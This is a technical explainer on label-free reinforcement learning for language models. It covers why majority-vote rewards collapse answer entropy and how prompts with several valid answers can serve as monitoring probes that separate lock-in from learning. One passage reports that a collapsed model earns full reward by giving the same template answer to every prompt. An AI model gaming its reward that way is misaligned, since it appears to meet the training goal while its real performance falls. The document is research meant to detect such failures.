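# Choosing unlabeled prompts that show whether falling entropy is lock-in or learning

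## Self-training without labels and why its entropy falls

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a reward scores each answer, and the model's parameters are updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from an answer key or an automatic checker, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. But answer keys cost money, and nobody may have one for problems at the edge of human expertise. Label-free training instead bases the reward on agreement among the model's own answers or on its confidence, with no outside check of correctness.

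Self-training without labels often works at first, but when it fails, the model typically grows more and more certain of answers that nothing supports. A developer who tracks only the model's certainty will miss this failure, because certainty also rises in successful runs. One remedy is to monitor the model on a fixed set of held-out prompts, chosen so that rising certainty on them is a bad sign. Choosing these prompts requires some understanding of what certainty means here and why label-free training increases it.

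### Policies, rollouts and entropy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over whole responses. A rollout is one complete response drawn from the policy. On a mathematics problem, a rollout contains some working and a final answer, and several rollouts on the same problem often end in different answers. The share of rollouts ending in each answer estimates the model's answer distribution for that prompt.

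Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives each half the time, the entropy is 0.69 nats. It falls to 0.33 nats when the model gives one answer nine times in ten, and to zero when it always gives the same answer.

This quantity is the answer entropy. Many training studies instead report token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution along a response. The two usually fall together, but token entropy can stay high when answer entropy is low, because a model may word its reasoning in many ways and still always reach the same answer.

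A reference model is a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of the model for comparison with later ones. It is often used in training too, where developers can subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current policy has moved from the reference model.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting method for training without labels. In each round, the model generates rollouts for a small batch of prompts, typically 16 to 64 per prompt. The software extracts the final answers, treats the most frequent answer to each prompt as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that agrees with it and 0 to the rest. One reinforcement-learning update follows, and the next round's votes come from the updated model. The justification is that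 an answer is right more often when many rollouts agree on it than when few do.

Confidence rewards give a response a higher score when the model is more certain, and they need no vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares several. One uses the average log-probability of the response's tokens, another uses negative token entropy, and a third, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform.

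### What the majority-vote update does

The mathematics is clearest for majority voting with a KL penalty. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the policy that maximises it: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Under majority voting r is 1 or 0. Responses that end in the majority answer therefore gain a factor of e^(1/β), and the others gain nothing. If the majority answer starts with total probability p, its new probability is

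p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each update multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β = 1 and a model gives one answer with probability 0.40 and each of three others with probability 0.20.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Each other answer | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

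The formula's only inputs are p and β, so the table is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

The compounding occurs because each round takes the current policy as its reference. With a reference model frozen at the start and β = 1, the best attainable policy would stay at 0.64 however many rounds followed. In practice, a frozen reference gives little protection. He and colleagues used no KL term in their default runs. When they added one with β = 0.005, the factor e^(1/β) was e^200, which puts the optimum at virtually 1, and the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

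Each step in the table also goes all the way to the optimum, whereas a real gradient update covers only part of the distance. He et al. model this with a step efficiency η between 0 and 1, the fraction of the distance that one update covers. They prove that p converges to 1 geometrically if the majority answer never changes and every update makes at least some minimum progress. When p is close to 1, the total probability of all other answers is multiplied each round by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 and η = 0.1, it falls by roughly 6% a round.

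They checked the theorem by training on single problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics questions, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share of the vote rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The share rose similarly on three other problems, and the majority answer didn't change on any of the four.

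The assumption of a stable majority is weaker in the ordinary runs, which use eight rollouts per vote rather than 1,024. For a question with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the chance of a vote of m rollouts missing the model's more likely answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the probability that a rollout is correct. If ρ is 0.3, the wrong answer is more likely, and a vote of 32 rollouts will miss it at most 8% of the time. More rollouts therefore make the vote more likely to match the model's preferred answer, even when that answer is wrong.

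When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance has a large effect on which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied ten-option multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. They count a question as locked in when the first answer, right or wrong, reaches probability 0.95. In one simulated example with eight rollouts per vote, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time. Noise in a few early votes decided the outcome long before either answer came near 0.95. In the question sets on which they continued training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions had locked in, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them. It is not known whether long free-form answers behave the same way.

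The usual optimisation algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also pushes entropy down. It scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If 90% of rollouts agree, each of them scores about +0.33 and each dissenting rollout about −3. At 99% agreement, the scores are about +0.1 and −10. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this growing penalty on dissent as the cause of entropy collapse under majority voting. According to a theorem in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the collapsed state is stable under standard training conditions, so small disturbances die out.

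### Early gains and later collapse

The formula accounts only for a model becoming more consistent, but the measured gains from label-free training are larger than that would produce. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true labels. They tested both runs on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or exceeded the true-label run. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on the test problems fell. Its token entropy fell faster than that of the true-label run.

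They then varied temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and found that training eventually degraded under nearly all settings. Even a run that combined every stabilising choice collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data. Confidence rewards also failed. For example, rewarding a response's total probability produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text.

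Other groups have seen the same curve. On the DAPO problems, Shafayat and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 400 to 600 steps and then declined. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the method on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.5% to 79.2% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 47.5% at the last. Results differ on the effect of using more rollouts per prompt. Bai and colleagues found that more rollouts delayed the collapse, while He and colleagues found that it came sooner with 16 or 32 rollouts than with eight.

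The early phase goes well even when many of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to all prompts sharing the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The errors from wrong votes on different prompts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so the batch as a whole moves the model almost exactly as true labels would. In their run on Qwen3-4B-Base, 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems began with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps, 13 of these had a correct one, about three times as many as chance resampling would give, although the model had not trained on any of them. Over the same 20 steps, true labels raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voting raised it only to 77.2%.

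Errors cancel only while they have nothing in common, and collapse seems to happen when they no longer do. Shafayat and colleagues inspected the outputs of their collapsed model and found nearly random tokens followed by one template answer, almost regardless of the prompt. Giving the same answer to every problem earns full reward under majority voting. Such a model has high token entropy and almost no answer entropy. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that wrong majorities cause the collapse. On three Qwen3 models, the accuracy of the votes declined steadily before performance dropped, and performance stayed stable when the researchers used the true labels to remove the wrong votes from training. The narrowing can also spread from one problem to another, which theories of a single problem do not explain, as Ding (2026) observes in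 *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*.

Collapse does not always happen. With 32 or 128 training problems instead of thousands, He and colleagues saw none over 600 steps. In another test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Agreement on those problems became nearly complete, and after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on every one, yet accuracy on separate competition problems improved. A model can therefore settle on wrong answers to some questions while getting better at others, so the failure has to be defined for each prompt separately.

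### Learning and lock-in

Let p* be the target distribution for a prompt, meaning the distribution of answers that a well-informed model should give. For "What is 17 × 23?", p* puts probability 1 on 391. Learning on a prompt is a change in the model's answer distribution p that reduces its KL divergence from p*, Σ p*(a) ln(p*(a)/p(a)). When there is one right answer, learning makes that answer more probable.

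Lock-in is concentration on one answer that no evidence warrants and that further training rounds reinforce. In terms of the two distributions, p(a) for some answer a is well above p*(a), and another round can be expected to push it higher or hold it there. A confident mistake that the next update would correct, as training on true labels tends to do, is not lock-in. Under majority voting, an answer that meets the first condition nearly always meets the second. Hwang and colleagues also count settling on the right answer as lock-in, but here it counts as learning, even if luck in the early votes caused it.

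Sharpening is training that raises the probability of answers the model already favoured, and it can be either lock-in or learning. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward (the average log-probability of a response's tokens) rather than a vote. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the answer the model initially preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong, and confidence rose on those three as well.

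This makes falling entropy hard to interpret. An ordinary question has one right answer, so the entropy of p* is zero, and a model's entropy falls to zero whether it learns that answer or locks into a wrong one. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answers have them. The last column of the table above would be the same whether the majority answer was 391, which is correct, or 381, which is wrong.

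The speed of the fall is a poor guide to whether a model is locking in or learning, even though entropy dropped faster under majority voting than under true labels. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained only on true labels, and token entropy still collapsed, at a rate that depended on the algorithm's clipping thresholds, the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training data. Entropy on a prompt correlated only weakly with accuracy on it. Accuracy still rose when they added a term that held entropy near its starting level.

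A single run can also involve both learning and lock-in. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote on the MATH-500 problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 67.4% to 79.3%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%. The model had become more reliable on many problems but had stopped finding the right answer to some others, and its average entropy over all 500 would show only a decline. An answer key would separate the two groups, but label-free training is meant for cases where there is none. Entropy can separate them without a key only on prompts where p* is itself spread out, because there a model that learns and a model that locks in end at different entropies.

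## What low entropy can and cannot show when a question has several right answers

A many-answer probe is a prompt with several valid answers, so its target distribution p* has entropy above zero. For example, "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" can be answered correctly with heat, fuel or oxygen. If a model has learned all three answers and nothing favors one of them, it should spread its replies over all three. If training then makes it answer "heat" nine times in ten, its entropy has fallen even though it has learned nothing more about fire.

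That is the intuition behind using such prompts to detect lock-in. In the full argument, the steps about entropy are theorems, but inferring a model's behaviour on the training problems from its behaviour on the probes requires evidence.

### Ambiguity and error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, start from the cross-entropy −Σ p*(a) ln p(a). This is the model's average surprise at answers that follow the target distribution, where its surprise at an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Adding and subtracting Σ p*(a) ln p*(a) splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

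cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the ambiguity of the question, or aleatoric uncertainty, which learning cannot remove. The KL divergence, which defined learning in the previous section, is the model's error, or epistemic uncertainty. It reaches zero when the model's answers match the target.

Applying the formula to real questions requires values for p\*. Tomov and colleagues estimated them for two datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, which extend earlier collections of questions with several answers. They had a language model rewrite each question to ask for exactly one answer, then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer. A second model checked that each passage stated the fact. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its target probability. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for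 fuel and 25 for oxygen, which they report as p\* = (0.35, 0.36, 0.29).

MAQA\* has 468 questions with a mean target entropy of 1.11 nats, and AmbigQA\* has 2,553 with a mean of 0.64. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains the exponential of entropy as an effective number, meaning that a distribution with entropy H is as varied as one with e^H equally likely answers. By that measure, a typical MAQA\* question has about three answers and a typical AmbigQA\* question about two.

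The estimates hold up when the source text changes, since counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. The assumption that a well-informed model should give answers as often as Wikipedia mentions them is weaker. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown models approaching these frequencies even with unlimited data. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses the datasets but gives a different reason for using the counts, which is that they don't depend on any model's predictions. For a probe, the exact shares often matter little. If each component of the fire triangle had a target probability of exactly one third, H(p*) would be 1.10 nats instead of 1.09.

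### What entropy reveals when there is one right answer

When a question has one right answer, a*, H(p*) is zero and the model's error is −ln p(a*). Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case, one for high entropy and one for low.

High entropy always means error, because a model whose answers are widely spread cannot give a high probability to any answer, including the right one. The model from the table in the previous section began with probability 0.40 on one of four answers and 0.20 on each of the others, for an entropy of 1.33 nats. With four possible answers, no distribution with that much entropy can put more than 0.40 on any of them, so the model's error is at least −ln 0.40, or 0.92 nats, whichever answer is right.

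Low entropy means knowledge only most of the time, and only for a model that is already good. An entropy of 0.33 nats or less forces the top answer to have a probability of about 0.90 or more. If that answer is right, the error is at most 0.11 nats. If it is wrong, the error is at least 2.3. Large errors of that kind can't be common in a model whose average error is small, and the theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let L be the model's average error over all questions and c the share of questions on which its entropy is below the threshold. Then the chance that a low-entropy answer is right is at least

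1 − L / (2.3 · c).

With c = 0.8, the guarantee is 84% at L = 0.3 and 19% at L = 1.5. There is no guarantee once L passes 1.84.

Label-free training can't measure L, because L is an average over right answers and computing it requires an answer key. L also gets worse in a failing run, because a model that locks into wrong answers becomes confident on more questions while its average error climbs. A guarantee that held at the start may therefore have lapsed by the end without any sign in the entropy.

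Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* They asked three vision-language models questions about charts, redrew each chart in eight styles without changing the data, and measured how often each model's answers agreed. Their theorem assumes that no single wrong answer takes more than a fraction 1/D of the total probability on wrong answers. A wrong answer then cannot get more than 1/D of the vote, so any agreement above that level proves the majority right. If the errors spread evenly over three answers, agreement above one third is enough, but if they all fall on one answer, no level of agreement is enough.

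On questions where the models' majority answer was wrong, the median D was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at roughly 67% to 75%. Estimating D also requires an answer key. Training on agreement tends to lower D, because rewarding agreement concentrates scattered errors on one answer. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own consensus across styles, accuracy fell in all five runs.

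The same divergence appears in text-only training. In *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own responses reached its best average accuracy, 70.5%, at step 150 and fell to 68.0% by step 300. Its entropy kept falling as its accuracy declined.

### Why the model's answers are not enough

Tomov and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the model's answer distribution alone, including entropy, can both rise with error and ignore ambiguity. For any distribution p over K possible answers, the error is zero if the target equals p. If the only right answer is instead the one to which the model gives its lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the error is at least ln K. Any statistic computed from p alone has the same value in both cases.

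If a model answers with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), its error is zero if the target distribution is the same, and 3.0 nats if the only right answer is one of those with 5%. More samples would give a better estimate of p, but they wouldn't help tell which case is true.

In their experiments, entropy predicted error better on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions with one accepted answer each, than on their own two datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each model, they compared pairs of questions and measured how often the one with higher answer entropy also had the larger error. Chance is 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*, and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous according to *The Role of Ambiguity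 in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), but the gap is large.

Sorting the questions by their target entropy, H(p*), gave a result that matters more for probes. The scores fell as H(p*) rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many of the measures dropped below 0.50, which means low entropy went with error. Entropy still carried information about error on these questions, but in the opposite direction, and the mixture of question types in the datasets had cancelled the signal out.

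A monitor can therefore use entropy if the kind of question is known in advance. Tomov and colleagues make the same point in an appendix for the extreme case in which p* is uniform over K answers. The error is then −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p(a), which anyone can calculate from the model's answers without further labels. They add that low entropy still necessarily means a large error if p* is only close to uniform. They set this case aside as unrealistic, because in ordinary use a model receives questions whose ambiguity nobody has measured. But a developer who builds a probe set can choose questions with a known and nearly even spread of answers. After that, the monitor needs only the model's answers.

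### What a fall below the target entropy proves

Suppose a probe has a known target entropy H(p*) and the model's answer entropy is lower. The two distributions must then differ, and the size of the shortfall sets a minimum on how much. The natural measure of difference here is the total variation distance t, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If K is the number of possible answers and h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability t, then

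|H(p*) − H(p)| ≤ t ln(K − 1) + h(t).

Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof. Let X be an answer drawn from p* and Y an answer drawn from p, with the draws linked so that they agree as often as possible, which is with probability 1 − t. The entropy of the pair equals H(Y) plus the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It also equals H(X) plus the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, so H(X) − H(Y) can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about X. That uncertainty is at most h(t) + t ln(K − 1). The first term covers whether X agrees with Y, and the second covers which of the other K − 1 answers X is when they disagree. Exchanging X and Y gives the same bound on H(Y) − H(X).

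Apply this to the fire triangle, with a model that answers heat 90% of the time and fuel and oxygen 5% each.

| | Heat | Fuel | Oxygen | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p* | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Model p | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The shortfall is 0.70 nats. With K = 3, the right-hand side of the inequality reaches 0.70 only when t is 0.23, so at least 23% of the probability is misplaced. The true value of t is 0.55, which is the excess probability on heat, and the KL divergence is 0.89 nats. The bound is cautious because it covers every pair of distributions with these entropies. It also proves little when the shortfall is small, since a shortfall of 0.10 nats guarantees a t of only about 0.02.

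A larger K weakens the guarantee, which is a problem for free-form answers because a model can produce any number of wrong ones. With 20 possible answers instead of three, the same shortfall of 0.70 nats would guarantee only that t is at least 0.12. Shirokov (2025), in *Semicontinuity bounds for the von Neumann entropy and partial majorization*, proves a one-sided version of the inequality that limits only how far H(p) can lie below H(p*). This version replaces K with the number of answers in the target distribution. The fire triangle has three, so the guarantee stays at 0.23 however many wrong answers the model produces.

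When the target is nearly even, a simpler argument gives a stronger result. If the entropy is 0.39 nats, the model's top answer has a probability of at least 0.87, however the rest is divided. The target gives no answer more than 0.36, so the top answer exceeds its target share by at least 0.51, whichever answer it is. Grouping the other answers together gives a KL divergence of at least 0.68 nats. These bounds are close to the true values, which are 0.55 for the excess and 0.89 nats for the divergence. The argument works whenever the entropy is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It also establishes the first half of the definition of lock-in, that some answer's probability is well above its target.

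Showing that further training would reinforce the answer requires comparing checkpoints, and so does showing that label-free training caused the concentration. Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of their models had almost zero entropy on most of the ambiguous questions. The tuned models also had considerably larger errors than the base models. A developer who starts from such a model will find many probes already below the target entropy before the first update.

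### Why an early fall may still be learning

The target entropy is fixed, and a model can start above it. A weak model asked about the fire triangle may give carbon, smoke, nitrogen and a dozen other wrong answers as well as the three right ones. Its entropy will be well above the target of 1.09 nats and should fall toward that target as the model learns.

The chain rule for entropy, which *Entropy and Diversity* derives, separates this kind of fall from the harmful kind. Let v be the probability that the model gives a valid answer. Then

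H = h(v) + v · H(valid) + (1 − v) · H(wrong).

H(valid), the valid-answer spread, is the entropy of the model's answers counting only the valid ones, and H(wrong) is the same quantity for the wrong ones. The model's error, KL(p* ‖ p), splits similarly because the target p* gives no probability to wrong answers. It equals −ln v, where v is the total probability the model gives to valid answers, plus the divergence between the target and the model's distribution over valid answers. Learning which answers are valid reduces −ln v, but fixing on one of them increases the divergence.

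The following figures apply both formulas to the fire triangle, assuming that the model's wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities.

| Model | v | Valid-answer spread | Answer entropy | Error (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.50 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| Well informed | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| Fixed on "heat" | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Between the first and second rows, the model drops most of its wrong answers. Its entropy falls by 1.04 nats and its error almost disappears. Between the second and third rows, it drops two of the valid answers. Its entropy falls by only 0.66 nats, but its error ends higher than in the first row. A monitor that raised an alarm at the steepest fall in entropy would flag the first change, when the model is learning, instead of the second, when it is locking in.

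There is some evidence that real models behave like the first two rows. Tomov and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones had much lower entropy on ambiguous questions and also matched the target distributions better. They attribute this to the smaller models' lack of knowledge, which scatters their guesses. Consistent with this, entropy was a fair guide to the smallest model's errors on MAQA\*, with a score of 0.69, but almost useless for the largest, at 0.52. Because the study compared finished models rather than checkpoints of one run, it shows only that a better model can have lower entropy on such questions, not how large the effect is during training.

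Learning can also raise entropy. A model that has learned only the answer "oxygen" will always give it, and its entropy should rise when it learns the other two. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be able to give more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, so the relevant list of answers depends partly on the model.

Calculating v directly requires checking the model's answers against a list of valid ones at every checkpoint, so the monitoring would no longer be unlabeled. It is more practical to check them once, when building the set, and keep only prompts on which the starting model already gives valid answers nearly all the time and spreads them widely. A model that starts in the second row of the table can lower its entropy by at most 0.26 nats by dropping its remaining wrong answers. A larger fall means it has either narrowed its valid answers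 or moved towards a wrong one, and a developer would want to know about either change.

### Is repeating one valid answer an error?

The most natural objection to this approach is that always answering "heat" is not a mistake, because the user asked for one component and got one. Calling the 0.89-nat difference from p* an "error" may be correct terminology, but the difference leaves no user worse off, and some would prefer a model that gives the same answer every time.

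The objection has support in the literature on diversity. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that whether sameness is a fault depends on the task. They want a model to give one answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", but they count different correct answers to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" as meaningful variety. Even for the second question, variety matters mostly to someone who asks more than once.

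In some tasks, narrowing to one answer does cause harm. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, note that it is generally harmless on benchmarks with a single correct answer but a problem in medical diagnosis, where a doctor needs to see the alternatives. They trained one model with true labels to give a single diagnosis and another to list three. When sampled three times, the single-answer model often repeated itself and scored 0.62 for diversity, against 1.00 for the model that listed its answers. But the single-answer model's top diagnosis was right more often, 50% of the time against 42%. Concentration therefore reduced diversity but improved accuracy, which is roughly what we would expect from the objection.

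Falling entropy on a many-answer probe may be harmless in itself, but it can indicate a problem elsewhere. Nothing a model could learn about fire would justify raising "heat" from 35% to 90% when other answers are also correct. The model never trains on the probe, so the change must come from updates on other prompts. If those updates push the model towards whichever answer it already slightly favours, they are likely to do the same on the training problems, where the favoured answer may be wrong.

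How far we can trust this inference depends on whether narrowing carries over between prompts. Wilson and colleagues' work on shared parameters and Ding's work on narrowing that spreads between problems suggest that it does, but neither concerns questions with several right answers. Entropy on the probes could also fall for a harmless reason: the model may learn a general habit of giving the most standard answer while its reasoning on mathematics stays intact. This may have happened to the instruction-tuned models of Tomov and colleagues, which collapsed on ambiguous questions after ordinary post-training. A fall on the probes is therefore a reason to investigate a run, but on its own it is weak grounds for stopping one.

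### Entropy that stays level while answers get worse

A probe can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real problem. If the model on the fire triangle replaced heat, fuel and oxygen with carbon, smoke and nitrogen in the same proportions, every answer would be wrong, but its entropy would still be 1.09 nats.

Subtler versions of this problem are more likely. One AmbigQA\* question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, with target probabilities of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that reverses these probabilities has exactly the target entropy but an error of 0.24 nats. Nearly even targets leave less room for this error because the valid answers have similar shares. Wrong answers can also hide a collapse among the valid ones. Suppose a model gives the valid answer "heat" half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among ten wrong answers. By the chain rule, its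 entropy is 1.84 nats, far above the target, although its valid-answer spread is zero.

Label-free rewards make some of these cases less likely than others. They reward agreement or confidence, so a run that goes wrong tends to concentrate probability on one answer rather than replace one even spread with another. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues inspected gave a single template answer, and its collapse would show on the probes as well. But the rewards act on the training prompts, and damage may take a different form on other prompts. A developer who sees level entropy on the probes can conclude that the model hasn't narrowed on them, but has to read some of its answers to find out whether they are still valid.

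## Ambiguous and multi-answer factual questions as probes

Question-answering datasets contain thousands of factual questions with more than one right answer, so they are an easy place to look for many-answer probes. Many of these won't work, however. A model's answers can vary because it doesn't know the answer, the question has several valid answers, or the question omits a detail that decides which answer is right. A fall in entropy means something different in each case.

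### One question in three forms

In the English Civil War of the 1640s, the Parliamentarians defeated the Royalists. Here is a question about the war in all three forms.

| Form | Question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Which faction won the English Civil War? | Parliamentarians |
| Several valid answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Parliamentarians or Royalists |
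| Underspecified | Which faction won the civil war? | Parliamentarians, the Union, the Spanish Nationalists and others, depending on the war |

Suppose a poorly informed model answers the first question with "Parliamentarians" 60% of the time and "Royalists" 40%, giving an answer entropy of 0.67 nats. If training makes it give one answer 95% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.20 whether the model has learned who won or has locked into the wrong side. The question therefore doesn't work as a probe, though it could serve as a single-answer control.

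If the model gives the same percentages on the second question, the same shift lowers entropy by the same amount. But here both answers are correct, so the fall is a sign of narrowing.

The third question also has a spread-out target distribution, but nobody can specify the spread because it depends on who is asking and which war they mean. In practice, the model may also answer about only one war. If it answers "the Union" 97% of the time, its entropy is about 0.13 nats, and training can't lower it by more than that. Entropy would also fall if the model learned to reply with a clarifying question about which war the user meant, but that would be an improvement.

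### Measured uncertainty on 539 question triplets

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three questions. They began with 592 factual questions from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), a dataset of clear questions that each have several valid answers. For the single-answer version, they picked one valid answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only that answer was right. For the second version, GPT-5 reworded the original question to ask for any one of its answers. For the third, GPT-5 removed a key detail from the single-answer version, for example changing "the Jammu region" to "that region" in a question about an Indian language.

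Graduate students then checked every question, using Google to verify the answers to the single-answer versions. They accepted 543 of the 592 "name one" questions as written, 497 of the single-answer questions, and only 348 of the underspecified ones. GPT-5 often removed so much from the underspecified questions that only "Who said that?" was left. The students fixed most of the faulty questions, and the researchers dropped a whole set if any of its three versions could not be fixed.

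Five models answered the questions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Goloburda and colleagues applied 16 measures of uncertainty, based on token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers, a mixture of the two, or the model's stated confidence. They scored each measure by discarding the most uncertain answers first and seeing how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it ordered them perfectly.

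All 16 measures did worse, on average, when the questions had several valid answers or were underspecified. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, is the measure closest to answer entropy. It averaged 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 on those with several valid answers, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and underspecified questions. Having several valid answers lowered the score most in the largest models. The score hardly changed for Qwen-2.5-14B and rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, so the averages imply a fall from about 0.60 to 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. This fits Tomov and colleagues' finding that entropy is a poorer guide to errors on ambiguous questions in larger models.

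Measured uncertainty was too high on questions with several valid answers and too low on underspecified questions. If a model divides its probability evenly among N valid answers, each has probability 1/N, so a measure such as −ln p gives ln N instead of zero, even though the model is never wrong. On underspecified questions, the models usually settled on one reading and answered confidently, with lower uncertainty than on the clear questions they got wrong.

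Both errors make it harder to detect wrong answers, but the first is useful in a probe because it adds the spread that the monitor tracks. The second is a problem because if the model has already settled on one reading, its entropy can't fall much further.

Some features of the experiment limit this conclusion. The models were less uncertain on underspecified questions than on wrong answers, but that doesn't show their entropy was near zero. They asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and three of the five never did, but their instructions were to give a short answer and nothing else. Goloburda and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, the kind usually used in label-free training.

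### Questions that start with little entropy

Evidence from programming supports the idea that a vague request often gets a uniform response. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly sampled programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. They counted two programs as the same interpretation if they gave the same output on every test input. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest integer.

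That task comes from MBPP, a standard set of beginner-level Python problems. On more than 10% of the original problems, the models consistently produced a single wrong interpretation. When the descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate reached 50% or more in some cases. These figures exclude cases where a model settled on the intended interpretation, so the share of vague tasks with no visible spread must be higher.

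For factual questions, the best evidence comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of questions from Google searches for which paid workers looked up every plausible answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* tests whether semantic entropy can separate AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the score was 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. One ambiguous question is what type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. If a model always says "granite", its answers don't show that the question is ambiguous.

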